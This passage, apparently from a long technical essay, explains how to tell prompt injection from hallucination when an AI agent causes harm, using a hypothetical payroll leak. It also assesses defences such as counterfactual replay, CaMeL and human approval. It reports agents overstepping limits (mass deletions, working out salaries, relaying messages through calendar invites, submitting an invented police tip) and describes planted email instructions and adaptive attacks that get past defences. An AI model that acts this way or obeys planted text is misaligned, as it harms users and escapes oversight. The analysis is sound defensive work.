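In the first case, a user asks an agent to delete all of last month's emails and all emails from a certain person. The user means only last month's emails from that person, but the agent deletes everything in either group. If 900 emails were from last month and 400 were from that person, with 30 in both groups, the user would expect to lose 30 emails but would lose 1,270. The agent's interpretation fits the literal wording, so better reading comprehension wouldn't necessarily help, but asking the user before deleting the emails would.

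In the next example, an agent without access to email finds that it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invite. In the last, an agent barred from the personnel system works out people's salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage, all of which it was allowed to open. Anthropic argues that finding methods the user didn't spell out also makes agents useful, and that NIST's frameworks have no category for the harm this can do.

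*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, counts an action as harmful if it is unsafe, goes beyond what a reasonable user would expect, and results from ambiguity in the request rather than an explicit command. The first example fits this test well. The calendar and salary examples fit it less well because, although nobody had ruled out the methods the agents found, nothing suggests that the requests were ambiguous.

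Hallucination is hardest to distinguish from misjudgment when an agent is wrong about what someone wants. An invented approval is a hallucination, because nobody gave it. The deletion request supports both readings, so misreading it involves no false statement. In the salary example, the classification depends on how the agent got its figures. If it correctly derived a salary from real documents, exposing that private information was a misjudgment. If an offer letter was missing and the agent filled the gap with a plausible but wrong number, that number is a hallucination.

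### Which conditions matter most

| Case | Did anyone intend the harm? | Where did the cause enter? | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt injection | Yes | Context | Prompt injection |
| Ordinary hallucination | No | Neither | Hallucination |
| Poisoned training data | Yes | Training | Data poisoning |
| Invented package name that an attacker registers | Yes, after the model invents the name | Neither | Hallucination that an attacker exploits |
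| Planted false fact | Yes | Context | Attack through the context; prompt injection only in the broad sense |
| Planted reason to disclose | Yes | Context | Prompt injection |
| Harmless text obeyed by accident | No | Context | Accidental instruction |
| False premise supplied in good faith | No | Context | Operator's error, sometimes with misjudgment |
| Agent's own mistake saved to memory | No | Neither at first, then context | Delayed hallucination |
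| Misjudgment | No | Neither | Misjudgment |

The most important condition in the definition of prompt injection is that an attacker's text reaches the context. Without it, the definition would also cover the outdated installation guide, which involves no attacker, and poisoned models, where the attacker's text never reaches the context. The requirement that the model treat the text as an instruction matters less, because among these cases it excludes only the planted false fact, which enters by the same route and can do the same damage. The requirement is still worth keeping, because a defence that stops planted instructions may let a planted fact through.

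The most important criterion for hallucination is that the model produced the falsehood itself. This excludes planted facts and the operator's mistaken premise, which are also false and may be just as plausible. But hallucination and misjudgment have the same answers in the table, so to separate them the definition must also require that something be false. An assistant that makes up the accountant's address has hallucinated. If it instead sends the right accountant a personnel file they shouldn't see, it has misjudged, though all its facts may be correct.

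## How to find out which of the two happened

An investigator looking into the payroll leak should first search the assistant's log for the address that received the file. In version A, the address is in the supplier's email. In version B, it appears nowhere before the tool call, so the model probably made it up. The search takes minutes and will settle many cases.

Searching the log won't settle every case. An attacker can encode an address or split it into pieces so that a search misses it. Some harmful actions, such as deleting a folder, contain no distinctive value to search for. Even if the log contains a planted instruction to delete the folder, the agent may have ignored the instruction and deleted the folder because of an unrelated error.

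### The counterfactual test

To find out whether a piece of content caused an action, the investigator can run the agent again without that content. This is a counterfactual test, and it works as follows:

1. Recover the full context the model had before the harmful tool call, and restore the mailbox and files to their state at that moment. Replace the real tools with simulated ones, so that the reruns don't leak the payroll file again.
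2. Decide what counts as the same action. For the payroll leak, it could be sending the file to any address other than the accountant's.
3. Run the agent many times from the original context and count how often the action recurs.
4. Remove the untrusted content, or neutralise it by rewriting it so that it keeps its facts but no longer gives orders.
5. Run the agent the same number of times from the altered context and count again.

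Step 3 estimates P(action | task, content), the probability of the action given both the task and the untrusted content. Step 5 estimates P(action | task), its probability given the task alone. If the first probability is much higher, the content caused the action. If the two are about equal, the agent would probably have taken the same action without the content, which suggests hallucination or misjudgment.

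The figures in this table are invented. They show how many runs out of 100 might send the payroll file to a wrong address.

| | Original emails | Emails neutralised | Emails removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A (planted instruction) | 90 | 3 | 2 |
| Version B (made-up address) | 35 | 30 | 2 |

In version A, neutralising the emails cuts the rate from 90% to 3%, so the planted instruction was almost certainly the cause. In version B, the rate goes from 35% to 30%. With 100 runs each, a five-point gap could easily be chance, so any instructions in the emails make no clear difference.

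The last column shows how the test can go wrong. In version B, the assistant learned the accountant's name and firm from the emails. When the investigator removes those emails, the assistant has nothing to build an address from and usually asks the manager instead. The rate drops to 2%, and a careless investigator would blame the emails even though they contained nothing harmful. Neutralising the emails avoids this mistake because it leaves the name and firm in the context. But it would also leave in a planted false fact, which contains no instruction to remove.

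### Making the comparison fair

Step 3 is needed even though the investigator already knows that the agent leaked the file, because in version B the leak happens in only 35% of runs. If the investigator removed an email at random and reran the agent once, the leak would not recur about two times in three, and that email would seem to have caused it.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a benchmark for diagnosing failed runs, includes this control. It restores a run to the point just before a suspected mistake, substitutes a corrected action and lets the agent continue five times. It then does the same with the original action and subtracts that success rate from the rate with the corrected action. Without this subtraction, a diagnosis would get credit for recoveries the agent would have made on a second try.

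A snapshot can fail to restore the exact state even when all the copies made from it match. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved snapshots of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same snapshot matched each other in all 24 states tested, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the software's position in its sequence of random numbers. When the snapshots included it, every restored run matched the original.

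Fixed rules, not a language model, chose the actions in that experiment, and the final outcome of the task never changed, so it is unclear how much such a mismatch would distort a leak investigation. But an investigator can't assume that reruns reproduce the original run just because they agree with one another.

Removing a long email also shortens the context, which can reduce errors on its own. An investigator can instead replace the email with harmless text of the same length, one of the changes Pakhomov and Nijkamp list. This would separate the effect of the email's content from the effect of its length.

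### Three automated versions

Some defences use counterfactual tests to check an agent's tool calls before the software runs them. In *MELON*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) reverse the test to examine P(action | content). They keep the content but replace the user's request with a neutral prompt to summarise it and carry out any instructions in it. If the model then makes a tool call similar to the one in the original run, the call evidently didn't depend on the user's request, and MELON reports an attack. In version A, the planted passage could trigger the same email without the manager's request, whereas in version B the emails contain no instruction, so the model should make no tool call when given the neutral prompt.

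On AgentDojo, the test environment with the simulated bank, MELON cut the average success rate of four kinds of attack on GPT-4o from 16.06% to 0.24%. It also flagged nine harmless tasks, or 9.28% of them. In all nine, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these were real security risks. That is a fair reason to stop the agent, but it would be wrong to conclude from the flag afterwards that a prompt injection had occurred, since nobody had attacked.

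Zhu and colleagues also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed. In 48 of them, the attacker's goal needed only a text reply, not a tool call. In eight, the model hallucinated. Four times it made up the information the attacker wanted, for example answering "iPhone X" without looking up the user's phone, and four times it called tools that didn't exist. These eight runs contained both an injection and a hallucination, and the test missed the injection because of the hallucination.

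*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the user's task and neutralises the content the agent has read. A language model rewrites that content, turning structured data into ordinary prose and instructions into statements about what the text says. For example, "Send the report" becomes "The text says that someone should send the report." The software then replays the agent's earlier actions unchanged and prompts the model for its next tool call. If the model makes the original call again, AttriGuard allows it. If the model picks the same tool with different arguments, a second model judges whether the original call fits the user's task. If the model doesn't pick that tool at all, AttriGuard blocks the original call.

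In the paper's terms, AttriGuard approximates the "control effect" of the content on a call:

control effect = log P(action | task, content) − log P(action | task, neutralised content)

With the invented figures and natural logarithms, this is about 3.4 for version A (90% against 3%) and 0.15 for version B (35% against 30%). Companies that sell access to models generally don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard uses a single rerun, which is quick enough for a running agent but gives weaker evidence than 100 reruns. A made-up address that recurs only a third of the time may well look like an attack. He and colleagues saw a related problem with Llama 3.3. Its tool calls on long travel tasks varied so much between runs that AttriGuard blocked legitimate ones, and the model completed roughly 20% fewer tasks.

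AttriGuard stopped every standard attack in tests with four models. In a harder test, an automated attacker could see how the defence responded and revise its text up to 200 times. It got past AttriGuard in 6.6% of 61 cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.8% with Llama 3.3. The same kind of attacker got past another defence, MELON, in 82.0% of cases with Gemini. An attacker who knows how a test works can therefore write text to fool it, so an investigator who relies on one test could be misled.

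*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) removes each source from the context in turn, including the user's request, and measures how much less likely the agent's action becomes. If removing an outside passage lowers the probability more than removing the request does, CausalArmor treats that passage as a suspected injection. A small open model calculates the probabilities in place of the agent's own model. In a simulated shop with an attacker who adapted to the conversation, CausalArmor reduced the attack success rate against Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%.

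An attack produces both weak support from the user's request and a sharp rise in the influence of one outside passage. Kim and colleagues don't treat weak support alone as a sign of attack, because a model that is simply failing at its task shows it too. An address the model made up might therefore show weak support from every source. That pattern would be a useful sign of hallucination, but the paper tested only attacks and ordinary tasks.

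CausalArmor also erases the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading a suspicious passage. Without this step, the average attack success rate rose from 0.29% to 1.75%. Leftover reasoning can also mislead an investigator. If the assistant wrote in its notes that payroll files go to the supplier's address, removing only the email leaves that note in the context. The leak then recurs, and the email appears not to have caused it. Restarting from a point before the assistant opened the email avoids this.

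### Finding the step where it went wrong

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) introduces a tool for finding the decisive step in an agent's run. In its example, a customer's message to a support agent includes a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and sends a confirmation. The refund call does the damage, but the agent has already made the decision by then.

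Causal Agent Replay redoes one step many times with the same model, each time rerunning everything after it. It measures how much less often the bad outcome occurs, with a confidence interval for each estimate. Because the later steps are also redone, even an irrelevant early step can appear to matter, so the tool picks the latest step at which redoing still makes a clear difference. It can also replace a tool result or edit the context, which lets an investigator run the counterfactual test at any step.

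Some failures need two things to go wrong, as when a model invents a package name and later installs the package without checking it. Suppose each of two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when redone, and the harm needs both. Redoing the first step also redoes the second, so the rate of harm falls from 100% to 9%, a drop of 91 points. Redoing only the second lowers it to 30%, a drop of 70. These drops add up to 161 points, more than the 91 there are to explain. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages each step's contribution over every combination of steps and gives each 45.5 points. In a test consistent with these numbers, Shah's tool estimated 44 and 45.

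Those tests used artificial models whose causes Shah had set in advance, and the demonstrations used simulated tools. The arithmetic is sound, but there is no evidence yet of how well the tool would work on a real leak.

Having another model read the log and name the mistake would take less work, but on a benchmark Shah cites, the best model identified the decisive step only about 14% of the time. Current models are more useful. Canale and Soulis gave 13 of them the records of 62 failed office tasks and asked each model for one replacement action per task. Grok 4.7's replacements raised the agents' success rate the most, by 51.3 percentage points over the control, although the differences between models were too small for a reliable ranking. Five of the tasks still failed whichever model suggested the replacement. None of the tasks involved prompt injection, so the results don't show whether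 a model can distinguish an attack from a hallucination. A model's diagnosis is still a reasonable way to choose which step to test first.

### Influence is not malice

A counterfactual test measures whether content influenced the agent, but honest content can influence it too. Suppose the assistant opens an accurate staff directory and copies the address from the wrong row. Removing the directory makes the wrong address disappear, just as removing the supplier's email does in version A. But nobody planted anything in the directory, so this is a faithfulness error, which is a kind of hallucination.

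Correct actions raise the same difficulty. If a user asks an agent to pay Alice, the agent may have to look up her account number, which must then influence the payment. But the user chose the recipient, and the lookup only supplied a detail.

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, built 24 matched cases to measure this. In each, they kept the user's permission and the action the same and changed only whether a needed value came from the user's request or from a legitimate tool. CausalArmor's original code was unavailable, so they scored the actions with their own reconstruction of its method, using both a Llama and a Gemma model. With both models, the harmless change of source moved the score toward the attack region in all 24 cases.

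They also tried a payment that the user had not authorised, to Mallory instead of Alice. On average it looked more like an attack than the authorised payment did, so the score carries some information about real attacks. But the harmless change moved the score further than the change of recipient did. With Llama, the harmless change shifted it by 1.18 on average, and the change of recipient by roughly half that. A threshold set so that it never flagged an authorised action caught only 12 of 48 unauthorised ones with Llama and 18 of 48 with Gemma.

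AttriGuard had a similar problem. Over 240 attempts of each kind, it blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones. The confidence interval for this difference includes zero, so AttriGuard may not actually block authorised actions more often. But the result provides no evidence that it blocks unauthorised actions more often, which is its purpose.

AttriGuard's weak point was the rerun, which automatically passed calls that recurred exactly, including 138 unauthorised calls and 70 authorised ones. The second model, which judged whether a call fitted the task, separated the two kinds better. Of the calls that reached it, 86 of 101 unauthorised ones (85%) and 112 of 169 authorised ones (66%) were blocked. AttriGuard can still be worth using. When Ahad and colleagues ran whole tasks with conflicting text in the context, it reduced the unauthorised outcome from 17 of 70 runs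 to 2.

An investigator therefore has to read the influential content as well as measure its influence.

| Does the action recur without the content? | What the content contains | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Nothing that explains the harmful detail | Hallucination if the detail is false, otherwise misjudgment; poisoned training data is also possible |
| No | An instruction to take the harmful action | Prompt injection if someone planted it, otherwise an accidental instruction |
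| No | Correct information that the agent contradicted | Faithfulness error |
| No | A false value and no instruction | Planted fact or somebody's honest mistake |
| No | A correct value that the task needed | Normal use of a tool, so the fault lies elsewhere |

To establish whether someone planted an instruction on purpose, the investigator needs evidence from outside the agent, such as who controls the address that received the file or whether other companies got the same email. Rerunning the agent can't establish intent, because a planted instruction and a leftover line from a forwarded thread can affect the model in exactly the same way.

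### Signs of uncertainty

A quicker approach is to check how uncertain the model was when it wrote the tool call, since a model guessing an address might be less certain than one copying it from a directory. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability more evenly across possible next tokens. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit, while a 90% to 10% split gives about 0.47 bits.

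Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, tested this with three small open models on AgentDojo. They compared entropy with a hidden-state probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether the model's next tool call will be wrong from its internal activity just before the call. They trained the probe only on runs without attacks.

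They measured performance with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong call gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Model | Entropy, no attack | Entropy, prompt injection | Probe, no attack | Probe, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.799 | 0.819 | 0.621 | 0.642 |
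| Qwen2.5, 14B | 0.736 | 0.763 | 0.695 | 0.702 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, 9B | 0.718 | 0.723 | 0.699 | 0.676 |

Entropy ranked wrong calls about equally well with and without injection, so it is useful as a general alarm, but a high value doesn't show whether injection or hallucination was the cause. The researchers counted a call as wrong if it didn't match the reference solution, so the errors in the injection runs include ordinary mistakes as well as any calls that followed the attacker's instructions. Bhandari and Lingthep warn against confusing attack detection with error detection.

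The probe did worse than entropy in most of these comparisons, though few of the differences were statistically significant. The clearest difference was on another kind of attack, called system override, where the probe's AUROC for the larger Qwen model fell to 0.431, worse than guessing, while entropy's was 0.758. All three models are much smaller than the ones companies usually give access to a payroll folder, and an investigator can't inspect a commercial model's internal activity.

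### The agent's own account

The agent that invented an email containing an attack and the one that wrote a confession after deleting PocketOS's database both offered fluent explanations. Such explanations are open to doubt because, according to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a model produces them through the same process as any other text, without access to the process behind its earlier output. He et al. point out that after a prompt injection, a compromised model can also make up a justification for the malicious action, and that attackers can exploit this.

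These accounts can still be useful. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models proposed edits to a text that were meant to change their own decision. Larger models succeeded more often, but a prompt that made the explanations look more like human ones also made them less accurate. An investigator could ask the payroll assistant which email it relied on, treat the answer as a lead, and test it by neutralising that email and rerunning the task.

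### The logs an investigator needs

None of these tests is possible if the company kept only the sent email. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, distinguish contextual causes, such as prompt injection, from errors in the agent's own understanding and decisions. To tell which applied, they recommend that companies keep activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools. For the payroll leak, an investigator would need:

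- The complete context at each step, with the source of every passage. It should include copies of web pages and shared files as the agent read them, because an attacker can change them later.
- Every tool call with its arguments and its actual result, which would reveal whether the assistant invented an address or carried on after a failed step.
- Everything the agent read from or wrote to its memory, with dates. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts and recommend recording this to detect tampering. It would also expose a wrong guess that the agent saved months earlier.
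- Approvals, including who gave them, when and for which action. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a security standard that asks for these details, and they would expose an approval that the model made up.
- The exact model version, its settings, the standing instructions and the tool definitions, since a rerun on an updated model may behave differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) argues that investigators also need a way to prove which version was running.

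Who writes the log also matters. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proposes that anyone making a checkable claim about an agent should name the records that would settle it and who writes them. If the agent writes its own record, an invented approval will look the same as a real one, so the surrounding software should record what happened. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that most agents use a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. It recommends storage that allows new entries but no changes to old ones.

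A log this complete is sensitive too. The payroll assistant's log would contain the salaries and account numbers that leaked, so the company has to restrict who can read it and may want to delete it early. But EU law requires companies to keep certain logs for six months, and Pustozerova and colleagues point out that even this may be too short. If the assistant saved a wrong address in March and the company first noticed in November, the record of where the address came from could already be gone.

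## Which safeguards work against which cause

Once the payroll company knows why its file leaked, it can look for a safeguard, but many safeguards work against only one of the two causes. The best-known design rule for agents strongly protects against prompt injection, but it also lets an agent work unsupervised in conditions where a hallucination can do a lot of damage.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

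*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three features that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The payroll assistant has all three, since it can open the payroll folder, read email from strangers and send mail. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft.

The trifecta covers only theft. An attacker who wants an agent to delete customer records doesn't need it to send anything. In October 2025 Meta widened the idea in its Agents Rule of Two, which also drew on a rule that Google's Chrome team uses for code that handles untrustworthy input. The rule concerns three properties:

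- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** the agent can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** the agent can change state or communicate externally. Changing state means altering something outside the model, such as a file, a record or a setting.

An agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session. If a task needs all three and the agent can't start again with an empty context, Meta requires supervision by a person who approves actions or by another reliable check. An agent can also change which two it has during a session. For example, it might browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens any internal system.

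An injection needs all three properties to steal or destroy something valuable. The attacker's text enters through A, reaches something sensitive through B and does its damage through C. Removing any one property stops such an attack even if the model doesn't recognise it.

### What a hallucination can still do

A hallucination starts inside the model, so it doesn't need property A. The three permitted pairs therefore give very different protection against it.

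Meta's example of an agent with A and B is a travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's private details. A person confirms every booking or payment, and the assistant can open only web addresses that came from trusted sources, not ones it constructed. The restriction on addresses also stops the assistant from opening ones it invented. But the assistant can still give the user a false answer, and the user may act on it. An employee at Meta exposed company data after following an agent's inaccurate advice, even though the agent itself didn't touch the data.

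An agent with A and C has no sensitive data to leak, but it can still send false information to strangers. Meta's example is a research assistant that fills in web forms using a browser with no saved logins. The invented homicide tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted to the Philadelphia police also fits this pair, because the model was reading public web pages and could submit forms, but apparently had no private data.

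An internal coding agent with B and C can access and change some of a company's production systems, the ones its customers rely on. To satisfy the rule, the company filters everything the agent reads according to who wrote it. Meta presents this design as a way to operate at scale with few human interventions. The filter keeps out attackers' text, but a coding agent can destroy data without it. When Gemini CLI lost Anuraag Gupta's files, it was carrying out his own request and acted as though a failed command had succeeded. An agent that meets the rule could make the same mistake in a production system while nobody is supervising it.

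The same filter could make version B of the payroll leak more likely. Suppose the assistant may read only email from colleagues. A colleague's message mentions the accountant by name, but the accountant's own messages, which contain the correct address, come from outside and never reach the assistant. The filter blocks the supplier's planted instruction, but it also withholds the correct address, so the model guesses one.

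This is consistent with Meta's warning in its post that satisfying the rule is not enough to protect against other threats, including "agent mistakes, hallucinations, excessive privileges". The danger is that a company treats the rule as a general test of whether an agent can run unsupervised.

### The objections to "safe"

Meta's original diagram labelled each permitted pair "safe". *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) welcomed the rule but objected to that label for the pair A and C, because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, not only those with private data, so an agent without B should be able to act only where nothing important is at stake, such as in a sandbox. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

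Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule consistent, but the operator must still work out in advance which systems matter. A police tip form is an ordinary public web page, and an agent choosing pages at random can reach it even if no one has classified it as sensitive.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who has found many injection flaws, raised a broader objection in the discussion of Willison's post, which frontpage reproduces. He wrote that even if prompt injection were solved, "we probably still would not be able to trust the model", because it might hallucinate or contain a hidden backdoor. In the same discussion, Ayzenberg called the rule a minimum bar for preventing the worst effects of prompt injection.

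In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, published on Embrace The Red, Rehberger concludes that security controls "must be applied downstream of LLM output". Software should check what the model is about to do, whatever the cause. Rehberger considers attacks more dangerous than ordinary errors but traces both to the same habit: companies gradually stop checking an agent that has worked well for a while.

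### Rare errors and repeated attacks

How much a company should spend on guarding against each cause depends partly on how often that cause would lead to a leak. The following rates are invented to illustrate how differently the two risks grow.

Suppose the company's assistant sends 10,000 emails a year and 10 of them (0.1%) go to an invented address. If 2% of emails carry sensitive files, the company should expect 0.2 leaks a year (10 × 0.02), or one every five years. The chance of at least one leak in a given year is about 18%.

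Now suppose an attacker sends the assistant emails containing planted instructions, and each has a 1% chance of working. Over 300 independent tries, the probability of at least one success is:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

Twenty tries would give the attacker about the same 18% chance as a year of accidental errors. The attacker also aims every try at something valuable, whereas 98% of the misaddressed emails contain nothing sensitive.

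A filter that stopped 95% of these attacks would lower the chance of success per try to 0.05%. The attacker would still have about a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 tries, which helps explain why Willison calls a 95% detection rate a failing grade in web security. The expected number of leaks from hallucination would remain 0.2, because the filter doesn't catch invented addresses.

Real attempts aren't independent. If the model detects a planted instruction once, it will probably detect the same text again, and the company may block the sender. Single attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time. At that rate, at least one of 200 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed, but the actual figure was 78.6%, presumably because some tasks were much harder to attack than others. Later attempts can also be more likely to succeed, because an attacker may learn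 from each failure and write a better email.

Hallucinations aren't independent either, since an assistant may repeat a wrong guess or save it and reuse it. The average can still be 0.2 leaks a year, but the leaks would cluster, with none at most companies and several at a few.

Multiplying 0.1% by 2% is also only correct if sensitive emails are no more likely than others to have an invented address. They may be more likely, since payroll files go out once a month, often to someone who seldom writes. If the assistant invented the address for 0.5% of the 200 sensitive emails, the company should expect one leak a year instead of 0.2. Some invented addresses don't exist, though, and messages sent to them will bounce.

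### Nine safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Against prompt injection | Against hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Input filtering | Partial. It catches familiar attacks, but attackers can reword them | None. There is no hostile text to catch, and the filter may remove facts the model needs |
| Instruction ranking | Good but not complete. The model is less likely to obey text from the wrong source | Very little. The model isn't obeying anyone when it makes up an address |
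| Separating control from data | Strong. Untrusted text can't change the agent's plan | Weak, unless the system also restricts who may receive the data |
| Training to abstain | Very little. The attacker supplies the detail the model would otherwise lack | Good but not complete. The model guesses less often |
| Checking facts before acting | Partial. It catches a wrong address, but not a harmful action that involves no false fact | Strong where a reliable record exists |
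| Least privilege | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| Fixed recipient lists | Strong for the channels they cover | Strong, except when the agent confuses two people on the list |
| Human approval | Depends on whether the reviewer notices | Depends on whether the reviewer notices, which is hard when a made-up detail looks right |
| Backups and undo | Can reverse deletions and alterations, but not leaks | Can reverse deletions and alterations, but not leaks |

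The first three safeguards deal with what the model reads and how far that content can influence the agent. They do little about errors the model makes by itself. The measures that help against both causes mostly limit or check the agent's actions, as Rehberger recommends.

Filters have a poor record against determined attackers. Willison describes *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper in which 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. They revised each attack until it worked. Most of the defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences, PIGuard and Model Armor, stopped every attack in a fixed set but let through 71% and 90% of the automated, adaptive ones, respectively.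 In a competition with a $20,000 prize fund, 500 human participants defeated all the defences.

OpenAI's developer guide *Safety in building agents* recommends structured outputs against prompt injection, meaning that one step of a workflow passes on only specific fields instead of free text. For errors caused by hallucination, misunderstanding or ambiguous requests, it recommends clear written policies with examples.

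Structured output can help against both prompt injection and hallucination if it restricts the content as well as the format. For example, a recipient field that accepts only three named people excludes an attacker's address and an invented one, while a field that accepts any valid email address allows both. Making the latter field compulsory might even lead the agent to guess, so the field should also accept an answer such as "unknown".

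### Separating control from data

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, protects an agent without relying on the model to recognise an attack. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that extends it, describes how it works. Applied to the payroll request, the steps would be:

1. A planning model reads only the manager's request. It writes a short program to find the accountant's address, fetch the March payroll file and send the file to that address.
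2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a detail from an email, a second model reads the email and returns the detail. This model has no tools and can't give instructions to the planning model.
4. The interpreter stores each detail with labels that record where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

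In version A, the supplier's planted passage can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads it. The passage might still cause the second model to return the attacker's address as the accountant's. The labels are meant to catch this error, because the policy denies the call if the payroll file's label allows only the manager and the real accountant to read it. The same check would stop a planted false fact that contains no instruction.

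Version B gets less protection. If the emails mention the accountant's name but no address, the second model may make one up. The interpreter would probably label that address as coming from the genuine emails, so a policy that checked only sources could accept it. If the planning model wrote an invented address into the program, the address would look like part of the trusted plan. In both cases, the label that restricts who may read the file would stop the leak. That part of CaMeL works like a recipient list and protects against both hallucination and injection, while separating the two models protects only against injection.

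*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while agents performed their tasks about as well as before. AgentDojo tests planted attacks, so we can't infer from this result whether CaMeL keeps agents from inventing details.

CaMeL also has practical drawbacks. Someone has to write the policies and keep the labels accurate. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that the plans are written in a restricted form of Python, which makes it hard to prove in advance how information will flow. And since the planning model can't read the emails, CaMeL is awkward for tasks where the next step depends on what an email contains.

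### Abstaining, checking and restricting

Training a model to abstain when it lacks information addresses the cause of hallucination. The model learns to ask for the accountant's address instead of guessing. Developers can encourage this by no longer rewarding guesses in their tests. This training does little against injection because the planted passage provides an address, so the model has no reason to ask for one.

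A check that runs before the agent acts works the same however certain the model is. Mail software could look up every outside recipient in the company's directory and hold any message whose address doesn't match. This would stop both versions of the payroll leak, as long as the check uses a record that outsiders can't alter. If the software searched the mailbox instead, it would find the attacker's address in the supplier's email and approve the message.

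A fact check can stop an action only if it tests a fact the agent has wrong. Confirming that the new folder existed would have saved Gupta's files. But if an attacker's email tells an agent to delete a real folder, every fact in the tool call may be correct. The call would then pass a fact check, and only a rule about who may order deletions would stop it.

Least privilege and recipient lists work against both prompt injection and hallucination because they limit what the agent can do, whatever the reason for its actions. Least privilege still leaves the agent the access its task needs, which may be enough for a leak. *Operationalizing CaMeL* similarly notes that if a sandbox permits outgoing email, a planted instruction can still get the agent to send sensitive data in a plausible message.

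A fixed recipient list narrows that remaining access. It will fail if the agent can add names, since a guessed or planted address could then be approved. It also covers only its own channel, so a list of approved email recipients would not have stopped EchoLeak, which used a web address. It doesn't prevent an agent from sending one approved recipient a file meant for another.

### Why human approval often fails

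Meta's rule relies on supervision when an agent needs all three properties, and many products rely on supervision more generally. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed five commercial agents and found that they depended heavily on asking the user for permission, despite extensive research on permissions that software could enforce without asking.

Approval works only if people read what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one routine permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

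The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, since it was replacing manual approval with an automatic system. Still, the decline over a session is hard to attribute to the artificial setting alone. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described similar behavior in their own work, such as clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

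In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove they are careless, because most commands are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan is a larger decision with more to disagree about, and people evidently object when they have something substantial to review.

A made-up address may be harder to catch than the commands in Anthropic's experiment, which were obviously dangerous. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that the information needed to judge an agent's action may not be in the action. For an outgoing email, a more useful approval prompt would also show that the recipient's address isn't in the directory and that nobody at the company has written to it before.

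Asking people to set rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants wrote permission policies for an agent, but 114 of their 140 rules only required the agent to ask later. Under these policies, 148 actions that went beyond the task still ran, and users had approved 133 of them. A flat ban would have blocked every such action involving private data in the study without blocking anything the tasks required, but participants couldn't have known that when they wrote their rules.

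*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of automated systems also weakens the skills people need to supervise them. If so, an office manager who has let the assistant handle payroll for two years may be less able to spot a wrong recipient than one who used to send the file by hand.

Companies can limit approval requests to actions that matter. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic cut approval prompts in Claude Code by 84% by automatically approving actions inside a sandbox. This works only if the sandbox is configured correctly. The company could let the payroll assistant search and draft freely, and have it ask the manager only before sending a sensitive file to a new address.

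### Using a second model as the reviewer

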